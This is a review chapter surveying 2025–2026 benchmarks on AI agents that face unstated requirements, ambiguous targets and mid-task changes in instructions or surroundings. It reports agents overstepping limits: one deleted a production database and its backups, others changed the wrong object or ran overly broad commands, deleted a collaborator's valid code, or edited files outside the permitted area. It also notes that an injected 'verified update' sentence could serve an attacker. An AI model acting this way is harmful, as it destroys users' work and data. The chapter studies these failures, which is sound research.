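*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to change the boots in a pending order to size 8 in the same material. The customer gives a name and ZIP code but doesn't have the order number and has forgotten the account's email address. One agent asks for these missing details sixteen times and never changes the boots. Another agent, which uses the same model after training in what information to seek, finds the account from the name and ZIP code, then the order, then size-8 boots in the right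 material. Under the ask-or-proceed rule, the second agent has no reason to ask, because its lookups have removed nearly all the doubt without any effort from the customer.

Now suppose the account has two pending orders, each with a pair of boots. The agent can't tell from the records which pair the customer means, so changing the more recent order would be a guess. A short question naming both pairs would settle it.

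*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested how agents chose between two interchangeable login modules when nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. Without a record of the decision, agents called the choice "a genuine tie" and picked the wrong module every time. When they had a note of the decision from an earlier session, they always picked the right one. The results were the same for a frontier model and the smaller Haiku, because even a more capable model can't infer a decision from code that doesn't record it.

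Each condition had only five trials, but if both models had been choosing at random, all ten guesses would have been wrong only about once in a thousand experiments. The agents probably shared a preference for one module, perhaps because of its name or position. If so, a second agent checking the first one's choice would probably have agreed with it.

### Requirements hidden in the surroundings

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents satisfy requirements that users expect but don't state. They wrote 205 scenarios in four categories for a simulated iPhone.

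| Category | Scenarios | Example request | Unstated requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment | Let emergency contacts through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files with no backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward the project emails to a new vendor | Remove internal comments about pricing |
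| Accessibility | 33 | Help a user with impaired vision set up video calls | Turn on high contrast, larger text and voice guidance |

Each scenario is a text file that lists the phone's apps and settings, the actions available, and rules the agent cannot see. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, carrying out each action as the file specifies. The agent receives the request and a description of the apps, and can take up to 50 steps but cannot ask the user anything.

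In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. In stereo, each person would hear only one channel, so the agent has to switch the phone to mono and centre the volume balance, which is set far to the right. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent must start it again. The user doesn't mention these steps, but the agent can discover that they are needed by checking the settings and the podcast app.

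GPT-5.2 grades each scenario by checking the agent's actions and the phone's final state against a list of criteria, usually three to five. The pass rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent met every criterion, and the partial score is the average share of criteria it met. The table gives both for ten of the 16 models, followed by the pass rate in each category.

| Model | Pass rate | Partial score | Implicit reasoning | Catastrophic risk | Privacy | Accessibility |
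|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% | 41.4% | 48.2% | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% | 45.7% | 35.7% | 30.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% | 24.3% | 39.3% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2% | 59.8% | 32.9% | 37.5% | 19.6% | 27.3% |
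| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3% | 59.8% | 25.7% | 35.7% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 58.4% | 31.4% | 32.1% | 21.7% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% | 15.7% | 30.4% | 15.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5% | 49.4% | 21.4% | 19.6% | 10.9% | 21.2% |

The other six models, all open-weight, passed between 5% and 22% of the scenarios. The leading pass rates are uncertain by nearly seven points either way, so the order of the top few models is not reliable. Each category contains fewer scenarios, so a gap of a few points within one means little.

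The pass rates are also a poor guide to how often agents would fail ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one met every criterion. While they were generating scenarios, another model made each one harder until the agent attempting it failed. One advantage of this selection is that a model had found each hidden requirement at least once.

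The researchers examined 156 runs in which agents met some criteria and missed others, focusing on cases where the missing information was available. Some agents acted without checking the calendar or the current settings. Others turned on the main feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. Extra reasoning time raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 1.5 points but didn't improve those of the other models. That makes sense if agents fail mainly because they don't look for the information, since they can't reason about settings they never opened.

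Telling an agent to consider the user's unstated need before it looks anything up may help a little. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small simulated town, where someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk. The agent first estimated the gap between the literal question and the real need, and this estimate set a limit on its lookups. Its score for covering unstated needs rose by 0.07. However, the limit alone did better than the full system, and the estimate was badly calibrated, with a correlation of −0.33 when a useful estimate would have a positive one. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, so a current model might judge the gap better.

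### Missing background in office work and software

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that missing background also hurts performance on professional work. Experts in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. In the standard test, where the prompt gives the full context, expert graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

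The researchers also ran a version with shorter prompts and less context, and performance fell. A model may have done worse because it overlooked a clue in the reference files or because the files contained no clue, so the drop doesn't show how good the models were at inferring what the user wanted. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) is a software benchmark that checks which unstated requirements agents recover. Its 163 tasks, 113 bug fixes and 50 new features, come from real changes to 31 open-source projects. Each task has three reference answers: a list of questions and answers about requirements the original issue left implicit, a plan, and the code that the project's developers adopted, along with its tests.

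To decide what kinds of requirement to include, the researchers interviewed ten experienced engineers about what they need to know before they start coding. GPT-5.4 then compared each issue with the finished change and the surrounding discussion, and listed what the issue had omitted. Two of the researchers reviewed every entry. The average task has 4.5 of these unstated requirements. For example, one issue reports that a program wrongly strips spaces from the ends of text when importing tab-separated files. The issue doesn't mention comma-separated files, but the fix must not change how the program handles them.

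The researchers ran six models in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, twice on every task, with nobody available to answer questions. On average, agents solved 31.5% of the tasks. The best combination, Kimi K3 in OpenCode, solved 49.7%. The researchers then used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the stage where each failed run first went wrong. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 46 of 50 runs.

| First stage to go wrong | Share of all runs, lowest to highest combination |
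|---|---|
| Requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5–17.8% |
| Writing code | 7.4–37.4% |

Agents recovered the purpose and scope of a change most reliably and did worse on implementation details. In Codex, they covered 42% of the unstated points about code structure and naming, and 42% of those about the meaning of data structures. In Claude Code, their lowest score was 54%, for code structure. Structure and naming conventions are often visible in neighbouring files, which suggests that these agents, like those on the simulated iPhone, don't look widely enough.

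Zhou and colleagues conclude that recovering implicit requirements is the main bottleneck, but their method favours that conclusion. When an agent both misses a requirement and writes faulty code, they count only the missed requirement. The reference answers also draw on the finished change, so some may record choices the developers made along the way that nobody could have inferred from the issue and the existing code. An agent would need to ask about such choices.

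The coverage figures may partly reflect how much an agent writes down. The judging model checks the record of the run for evidence, and an agent can satisfy a requirement without mentioning it. OpenCode had by far the lowest coverage of the reference plans but solved 33.0% of the tasks, slightly more than either of the other two harnesses.

The harness also affected where runs failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 40% of the tasks in both Claude Code and Codex, but its first error was about the requirements in 40.5% of its runs in Claude Code and 26.4% in Codex. More of its failures in Codex came from faulty code. Either the harness changes how well the model recovers requirements or it changes what the judge can see in the record.

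An agent often needs to both look for requirements and ask about them. In SWE-Clar, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from freelance programming jobs, the agent can find some of the client's requirements in its workspace files and has to get the rest from the client.

### Learning from a user's earlier sessions

Files may not show what a particular person means by a word. A programmer who asks an assistant to "normalize" data might want each value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, or converted to the number of standard deviations it is from the mean. Someone who had worked with her before would probably know which she meant.

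Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, tested whether models can learn such habits. They rewrote short programming problems from HumanEval, a public benchmark, as requests from simulated users, each of whom consistently left out or obscured the same kinds of information. For each user, the model received the record of five finished sessions and then attempted five new problems. It could ask questions or submit code, and had eight turns to produce a working solution.

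Across 12 models, access to the earlier sessions raised the share of problems solved on the first turn by an average of 15.6 percentage points and the share solved within eight turns by 6.8 points. The sessions therefore more often helped models solve a problem with fewer questions than solve one they would otherwise have failed. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving 60.3% of problems on the first turn with the sessions and 24.3% without them.

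These gains don't all come from knowing the user. For three of the models, the researchers replaced the user's sessions with the same number of sessions from other users. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first turn. The last column shows results for a method in which another model checks the history first.

| Model | No history | Other users' sessions | User's own sessions | Own sessions, checked first |
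|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.5 improved about 93% as much with strangers' sessions as with the user's own, and GLM-5.2 improved 57% as much. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement from strangers' sessions to general patterns in coding and dialogue, but shared habits could also explain it. Each simulated user had two habits from a common set of six, so a randomly chosen stranger would share at least one with the user about 60% of the time. The comparison would then understate what the model learned about the individual. Another possible explanation is that the sessions showed the model that the problems came from HumanEval, whose solutions it had probably seen in training.

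The checking step in the last column sensibly guards against careless inference. The second model looks for consistent evidence of how this user resolves similar ambiguities. If it finds enough, it points the assistant to the most useful session; otherwise, it lists what is still unclear so the assistant can ask. In most comparisons, general-purpose memory software did worse than supplying the raw sessions. With one such system, mem0, GPT-5.5 solved only 11.7% of problems on the first turn, perhaps because the software is designed to store facts about a user rather than habits of speech.

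People also seem to benefit from agents with memory. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), participants needed fewer turns to get a satisfactory answer as the sessions went on, and their satisfaction rose.

### Old preferences in new situations

The simulated programmers never changed their habits, so that experiment couldn't show the harm an agent can do by applying a preference that is outdated or was meant for another task. Suppose the head of finance doesn't want customers named in the board's slides, and the agent applies that rule to the bank's document too. The bank may need those names to judge how much of the company's revenue depends on a few buyers.

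Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested for this kind of error with preferences about the agent's conduct, such as how much it explains and when it may act without permission. Each agent worked with four simulated users, based on disguised television characters, for 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users never stated their preferences and only reacted to what the agent did. Some preferences differed between work and private life. For example, a user might let the agent act alone at work but want to approve any message to family. Each user also changed five preferences after the agent did something with an unwelcome result.

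The researchers compared four memory systems on four models. Agents whose memory systems searched stored records for relevant passages did no better than agents with no memory. Agents that kept notes in files chose correctly more often, but they also applied preferences in situations where those preferences didn't belong. Agents struggled to adapt when preferences changed, and to override their default behaviour even when the right preference was available. Preferences about conduct may be harder to learn than a programmer's use of "normalize", since they compete with habits the model acquired in training.

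Written instructions can go out of date too. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* reports that when a project's written standard conflicts with its code, agents follow the standard even if doing so leads to worse code. An outdated conventions file therefore did more harm than no file. A memory should record when and where a preference applied so the agent can tell whether it fits the present case.

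### Guessing on live systems

A wrong inference can cause serious damage when an agent works on live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a reported incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent doing a task meant for a test environment deleted the production database and its backups.

The benchmark UnderSpecBench contains 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task comes in 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels), and whether the action affects a contained or shared system (two levels). The environment and the correct action stay the same, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. Agents ran commands without waiting for approval.

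A program compares the system's state before and after each run. A run is a safe success if the agent makes only the intended change. It has a wrong target if the agent changes a different object, and is out of scope if the agent does more than the task requires, for example by using too broad a command. A run can have both faults. The table gives shares of all runs.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Out of scope | Either fault | Asked a question |
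|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for runs with at least one fault, 55.8% to 67.8%, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Two of the three models are small, and better models now exist. The setup also omits the background knowledge a real operator would use to identify the right object.

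Agents performed worst when the target was vague. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often work out what the user wants done with a clearly identified object, but when several objects fit the description, nothing in the surroundings may show which one the user means, as with the two pairs of boots.

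Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, probably because they could see the candidates and name them in a question. But DeepSeek V4 acted almost as often with the vaguest targets (81.3% of runs) as with exact ones (82.9%). The possible damage made little difference to how often any of the agents acted. Overall, they acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, although agents should ask more often under the ask-or-proceed rule when a mistake would do more damage. Only the wording signalled the greater danger, so the agents may have missed it rather than ignored it.

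Asking more questions did not always reduce mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but about the same share of runs had a fault. It acted less often in Codex, but the reduction came entirely from safe successes, so it wasn't holding back in the cases where it was most likely to be wrong.

Whether an agent that guesses freely is worth using depends on how much harm its mistakes do. In OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 had 17.0 more safe successes per hundred runs than Claude Haiku 4.5, but also 18.4 more runs with a fault. If unfinished runs do no harm, DeepSeek V4 is the better choice only when the harm from an average fault is less than about 92% of the value of a safe success. That might be true for clearing temporary files, but not for work on a production database. The comparison also favours DeepSeek V4 because Haiku asked questions in 38.3% of its runs and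 got no credit for them. Those runs might have ended in safe successes if somebody had answered.

DeepSeek V4's safe successes show the benefit of inference, since the user gets the right result without answering any questions. But its faulty runs can look the same to the user, because the agent also finishes the job without asking anything. The constraint gaps in AM-Bench had the same effect, since agents delivered complete work that broke a rule. The user can't detect these mistakes from the agent's confidence, because an agent that has mistaken one old database for another has no doubts to report. It can still tell the user which database it is about to delete and why it chose that one, which gives the user a chance to stop it.

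## Revising work when instructions or conditions change midway

The head of finance asks for revenue by product instead of by region after the agent has finished half of the slides. The agent now has to revise its own work, and it can go wrong at four points.

### The steps of a revision

First, the agent has to see the message, understand that products replace regions rather than being added to them, and judge whether the sender is entitled to change the request. The head of finance is, but a customer whose email in the sales folder suggests a different layout is not.

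Next, the agent has to decide which finished work is still valid. Suppose it has made three slides showing total revenue, revenue by region, and a forecast for next quarter. The total doesn't depend on the breakdown, so that slide can stay, but the regional slide can't. The forecast also needs revising, which is easy to overlook because its title doesn't mention regions. The agent calculated it from regional growth rates, so it still includes sales of the product line that the company is closing.

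Then the agent has to undo or repair the rest. It replaces the regional slide, recalculates the forecast by product, and leaves everything else alone, including a footnote the head of finance has since typed on the first slide.

Finally, the agent has to check the result against the current requirements. If it used the morning's checklist, it would still check that every region appears. Now it has to check that the products add up to the total and that no customers are named, since that rule still applies. An agent can send a reassuring reply even if it has failed at one of these steps.

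### Web tasks interrupted by a message

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six models on InterruptBench, which uses 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite each task as an initial request and a later message, in three ways. In an addition, the later message supplies a detail missing from the request. In a revision, it corrects a mistake in the request. In a retraction, it withdraws an extra condition. Together, the two messages always amount to the original task, so the original answer still applies.

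The researchers first ran each agent on the rewritten request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. The table shows success rates calculated from the paper's counts, and the rates in brackets are for runs where the message never came. The appendix swaps the definitions of two outcome labels, so the table uses the main text's definitions, the only ones that match the success curves.

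| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The type of change had little effect on how often a model succeeded in the end, but it greatly affected how much the message announcing the change mattered. An agent that never receives a correction almost always fails, while one that never receives a retraction sometimes succeeds, probably because an answer that meets an unnecessary condition can also meet the request without it.

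Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions remains a bottleneck. They don't report how often the same agents succeed when given the whole request at the start, so their figures can't establish this. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 45% of the tasks interrupted by an addition, but it might have failed most of those without any interruption.

The efficiency results compare interrupted runs with runs without the message. The table gives the average change in the number of actions and output tokens.

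| Model | Actions, addition | Actions, revision | Actions, retraction | Tokens, addition | Tokens, revision | Tokens, retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.0 | −4.4 | −8.1 | +138 | −785 | −1,061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.8 | −2.6 | −5.4 | +671 | −202 | −137 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −6.7 | +1,699 | −204 | +9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −6.4 | +186 | −49 | −330 |
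| Qwen3 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −5.8 | +38 | −99 | −156 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.5 | +1.2 | −1.7 | +89 | +1,146 | −287 |

The researchers take the negative numbers to mean that informative interruptions save work, but the counts for interrupted runs probably leave out the actions before the message. In the retraction tasks, Opus averaged 20.2 actions when no message came, so a message 60% of the way through would arrive after about 12. Its interrupted runs averaged only 12.1 actions, which would leave almost none for the work after the message. If all 12.1 actions came after the message, the whole run took about 24, and the interruption added work.

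Haiku wrote 44% more text with an addition than without one, and Opus wrote 8% more, although neither took more actions. Haiku's largest increase, about 2,600 tokens, came on tasks it failed both with and without the message, so much of its extra deliberation did not help it succeed. The agents that recovered did so quickly. Opus had succeeded on about 50% of the tasks with an addition by its tenth action after the message, and on about 55% by its thirtieth.

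One pair of runs shows where a revision can fail. The user asked to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent had requested a route from downtown Pittsburgh, the user added that the trip would start at Randyland, an art site elsewhere in the city. In the failed run, the agent took in the message but left the old starting point in the "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering.

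Changing one field requires only a small repair. Zou and colleagues say that their interruptions "do not invalidate progress already made", so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent notices a change and makes a local fix. It is a weaker test of whether an agent can sort through hours of finished work.

In a further test, users sent up to three messages of mixed types. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Some rise was inevitable because each message supplied something the task needed. However, the final 42% was about 10 points below Opus's rates in the test with a single change. The requests in the two tests differed, but the gap suggests that several changes are harder to handle than one.

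### Messages that arrive during reasoning

Harnesses usually deliver a user's message between actions. Current models may reason for several minutes before acting, so a change that arrives during that time has to wait. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested inserting the message directly into the reasoning instead.

Researchers altered problems from mathematics and programming benchmarks, then wrote an update to each that restored the original. In one altered problem, the 12 best students in each of four grades try an escape room in groups of six, for 45 minutes per group. That makes eight groups and six hours. The update reduces the number of students to ten per grade and increases the group size to eight, which makes five groups and three hours 45 minutes. A model that has already written down 48 students has to replace that number.

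The researchers recorded each model's full reasoning, cut it at points from 10% to 90% of its length, inserted the update and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late. When updates came 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the resulting errors involved what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model noticed the update, questioned whether it was genuine, and continued with the old problem, even though the system prompt had warned it to expect updates. GPT-5 labeled the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of 50 examples.

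These models detected the change but did not treat it as valid. After the update, the researchers added a few sentences, written in the model's voice, saying that it had verified the update and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the problem on the easier mathematics sets and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. A paraphrase of the sentences worked about as well. Revising also usually took less reasoning than starting again. With the added sentences, GPT-OSS-20B kept the same accuracy on programming problems wherever the update came, and it never used more than 110% of its usual amount of reasoning.

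An agent that reads web pages and emails should have some doubt about instructions, because an attacker can plant them there. A sentence claiming that the user has verified something would presumably work just as well for an attacker. A harness that marks which messages really come from the user would be a safer way to get the same benefit.

The main results come from small open-weight models, because the experiment requires access to a model's reasoning as it is produced. Models added later include the larger GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which showed the same weaknesses. GPT-OSS-120B was less sensitive than the 20B version to the wording around an update, but it did worse when the user only asked it to hurry. It stopped reasoning almost immediately in 52.8% of those cases, compared with 30.7% for the smaller model. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the researchers could only imitate the test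 by turning off the model's own reasoning and having it write out its thoughts in the answer. Self-doubt appeared there too, but this is weak evidence of how the model normally reasons.

### Continuing the same run with and without a change

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to show whether an agent failed because of a change or would have failed anyway, which InterruptBench couldn't do. The agent first works on an existing software task, such as a bug report for the Django web framework, for a set number of actions. The test program then saves the agent's history, its files and the state of its tools, and restores them twice to create two copies. One copy continues as before, while in the other something relevant to the task changes. Each copy may use up to a million more tokens. The researchers score the unchanged copy against the original requirements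 and the changed copy against those that apply after the change.

The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change, built on tasks from 17 software projects. In each scenario, an agent that ignores the change must fail, and it must still be possible to finish the task with the available tools. The researchers used prepared solutions to confirm both conditions before testing any agent.

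Each change occurs at nine positions, which gives 1,080 pairs of runs per system. The positions run from 10% to 90% of the way through the part of a reference solution that comes before the first step affected by the change. An agent following its own route may have done more or less by then.

GPT-6 Astra, running in the Codex app, succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged copies and 24.79% of the changed ones. It succeeded in both copies in 20.34% of pairs, a measure the researchers call paired success. All 17 systems did worse after a change, and none retained much more than a third of its successes.

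Two copies can also have different outcomes by chance, since the researchers didn't control the models' randomness. In about 4.5% of Astra's pairs, the changed copy succeeded and the unchanged one failed. But random differences occur in both directions, so they can't explain a 43-point fall in the average.

### When the instructions change

Only three of the 12 kinds involve changed instructions. A constraint that applied all along, such as the ban on customer names, may come to light. A reviewer may correct the work, or someone with authority may change the goal, as the head of finance did with the product breakdown.

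Huang and colleagues single out newly disclosed constraints as a persistent weakness. Thirteen of the 17 systems had no paired successes on them. Claude Fable 5.1 did best with 16.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 14.9%.

The researchers published detailed records of six runs with changed instructions, all by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent succeeded in none of these, but it succeeded in three of the copies whose instructions stayed the same. One task was to make SymPy, a mathematics library, display digits after Greek letters as subscripts. During the run, a further rule about handling Unicode characters became available in a list of requirements that the agent could query. The agent widened a search pattern, added a test and finished without ever querying the list, so it failed at the first step of revision.

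In a task for Fluentd, which collects log data, the agent acted on a reviewer's new feedback but broke a requirement that still applied. The reviewer wanted connections that close during a shutdown to produce only low-priority log messages. The agent's new code returned an empty result when a delivery's acknowledgement data was missing, but the delivery still had to count as failed.

In one task, the original goal was to stop Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, from searching for duplicate code when a threshold is zero. The revised goal also required that Pylint not read the files in that case. The agent's repair was incomplete because it made the function that reads files exit early, but another part of the program still ran its comparison.

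These six runs are too few to estimate a rate, and they come from the first scenarios the researchers built. But they show that agents can fail at different steps when instructions change. A clearer announcement would probably help in the SymPy case, but not in the Fluentd or Pylint cases, where the agent had already read the new instructions.

### When the surroundings change

The other nine kinds of change leave the instructions unchanged. Seven alter code, tools, running programs or outside systems. In the other two, the agent receives outdated evidence or evidence from the wrong place. The table lists paired success for the kinds that Huang and colleagues discuss in detail.

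| What changes | Paired success |
|---|---|
| A user adds code where the agent is working | Kimi K3 63.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 60.8% |
| A collaborator changes code that the task depends on indirectly | GPT-6 Astra 57.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 39.3% |
| An action has a different outside effect than its response suggested | GPT-6 Astra 22.1%, GLM-5.3-Flash 18.5%, 13 systems 0% |
| A process, lock, port or cache changes | MiMo V2.5-Pro 0.6%, all others 0% |
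| A tool or login session changes | All 17 systems 0% |
| Evidence refers to an earlier state | All 17 systems 0% |

Some agents cope quite well when new code appears in a file they are editing, perhaps because they see it the next time they read the file. They do much worse when they have to suspect that something outside the code has changed.

An agent can adopt a change made midway through a task and later undo it. In a run on Django, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make the framework cancel out pairs of database instructions that add an index and then remove it. During the run, a collaborator added a function that decides when Django may combine such instructions. The agent noticed the function and used it at first, but later deleted it and compared the names directly. All 39 original tests passed because they predated the function, but the separate check for the collaborator's work failed.

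The agent wrongly discarded somebody else's valid work as if it were its own, and its tests could not detect the mistake. Deleting the head of finance's footnote from the quarterly report would be a similar mistake, and the figures would still add up. An agent that checks only the original requirements would miss both mistakes.

The zero scores should be interpreted with more caution. In one scikit-learn task, the agent learned that its source of evidence was outdated and switched back to the current one. It then edited the code correctly and passed the task check, but the run failed because the scoring required it to request the evidence again before its first edit. The agent also edited files outside the permitted area. When 17 quite different systems all score zero, the scenario's requirements may be part of the reason, as with the missing constraints in AM-Bench. Every SWE-Shift scenario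 has at least one prepared solution that passes, so success is possible, but whoever wrote that solution knew which checks to expect.

### Ambiguity and adaptation on a simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agents, in the same harness, on both unclear requests and changing conditions. The benchmark simulates a phone with 12 apps. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the underlying platform, explains that events change the contents of the apps while the agent is working, whether or not the agent acts.

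In the ambiguity tasks, the request is impossible, contradictory or unclear, and the agent should ask the user about it. For example, one user wants an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. on six consecutive days, and existing calendar entries presumably cause the problem. In the adaptability tasks, something happens that the agent has to respond to. For example, a user is meeting a friend to view a property and wants the calendar updated if the friend suggests another time. The table also gives scores for ordinary tasks that mainly involve searching or carrying out actions.

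| Model | Actions | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 64.2% | 39.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 26.2% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 62.1% | 60.6% | 27.3% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 57.7% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2% | 36.0% | 8.3% | 24.0% |

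Asking about a faulty request and adapting to an event appear to be different skills. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about half as high as GPT-5 on ambiguity but matched it on adaptability. Kimi K2 did worse than Gemini on ambiguity but better on adaptability. More reasoning helped GPT-5 with both. These models all date from 2025, so the pattern is more useful than the scores themselves.

The adaptability score doesn't measure how agents respond when a user changes their mind. In the property example, the user tells the agent in advance how to handle the friend's reply. The agent has to notice an event and follow an instruction it already has, which is easier than working out how a new instruction affects finished work.

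Froger and colleagues also found that an agent can respond correctly but too late, because the simulated clock keeps running while a model reasons. With high reasoning, GPT-5 passed none of the tasks with deadlines. When the researchers stopped the clock while it reasoned, it passed 34.4% of them.

### How timing affects revision

A late change should be harder to handle because more finished work may depend on the old requirements. In SWE-Shift, the strongest systems did worse when changes came late. Paired success was lower when the change came in the last three positions than in the first three, by 20.1 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, 15.4 for Claude Fable 5.1, 12.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.9 for Claude Opus 5. If Astra's success rate in the middle positions was halfway between its early and late rates, it fell from about 30% to about 10%.

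Other systems did slightly better after late changes. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 3.0 points, Kimi K2.6 gained 2.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash gained 1.6. Their overall paired success was between 5% and 8%, so their scores had little room to fall. The researchers report no margins of error, so the gains may be due to chance.

The token limit may also exaggerate the harm from late changes. Each copy's million tokens include the history, which the model rereads at every step. The limit therefore allows at most 50 steps with a 20,000-token history and fewer than ten with a 100,000-token history. When a change comes late, the agent has more work to repair, but its longer history leaves it fewer steps.

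On InterruptBench, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of tasks when the interrupting message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came 80% of the way through, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models make good use of their earlier progress and smaller ones are hindered by it. Their evidence for the smaller models is unreliable because of what looks like a copying error. The published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 are identical on all five websites at three of the four interruption points, and so are those for Qwen3 and Mistral at the last point.

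The amount of work a change invalidates could explain why Opus's results on InterruptBench and SWE-Shift differ. InterruptBench's messages leave most progress intact, so an agent that receives one late has already done much of the necessary work. The changes in SWE-Shift may require the agent to rework code it has already written.

### Clearing away the old conversation

Huang and colleagues tested whether agents would do better with help after a change. They gave five of the weaker systems three kinds of help, each added to the ones before. They told the agent that something had changed, showed it the current state, and removed the conversation from before the change.

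Together, these measures raised paired success by 6.0 to 8.7 points, to between 10.9% and 17.5%, roughly double the original rate or more with the same models. In four of the five systems, removing the old conversation produced the largest gain. This fits Laban and Hayashi's finding that chat assistants relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. But removing the history also leaves more of the token limit for new work, so part of the gain may be unrelated to outdated assumptions.

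Each doubling of the token limit up to four million added between 0.8 and 2.7 points, but raising it from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 in total. Even at the highest limit, paired success was no higher than 12%. Most failures therefore remain when the agent has plenty of tokens, and most also remain when it knows about the change and can see the current state. Better harnesses would help these models but wouldn't be enough.

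### How the tests shape the scores

A SWE-Shift run succeeds only if it passes every check that applies, and the changed copy has three more checks than the unchanged one. The agent must also inspect the new state before editing anything, carry out the recovery steps in the right order, and confirm the result after its last edit. If an agent did everything else as well as before and passed each of these extra checks 72% of the time, independently, its success rate would fall from 67% to 25%, which would account for all of Astra's decline.

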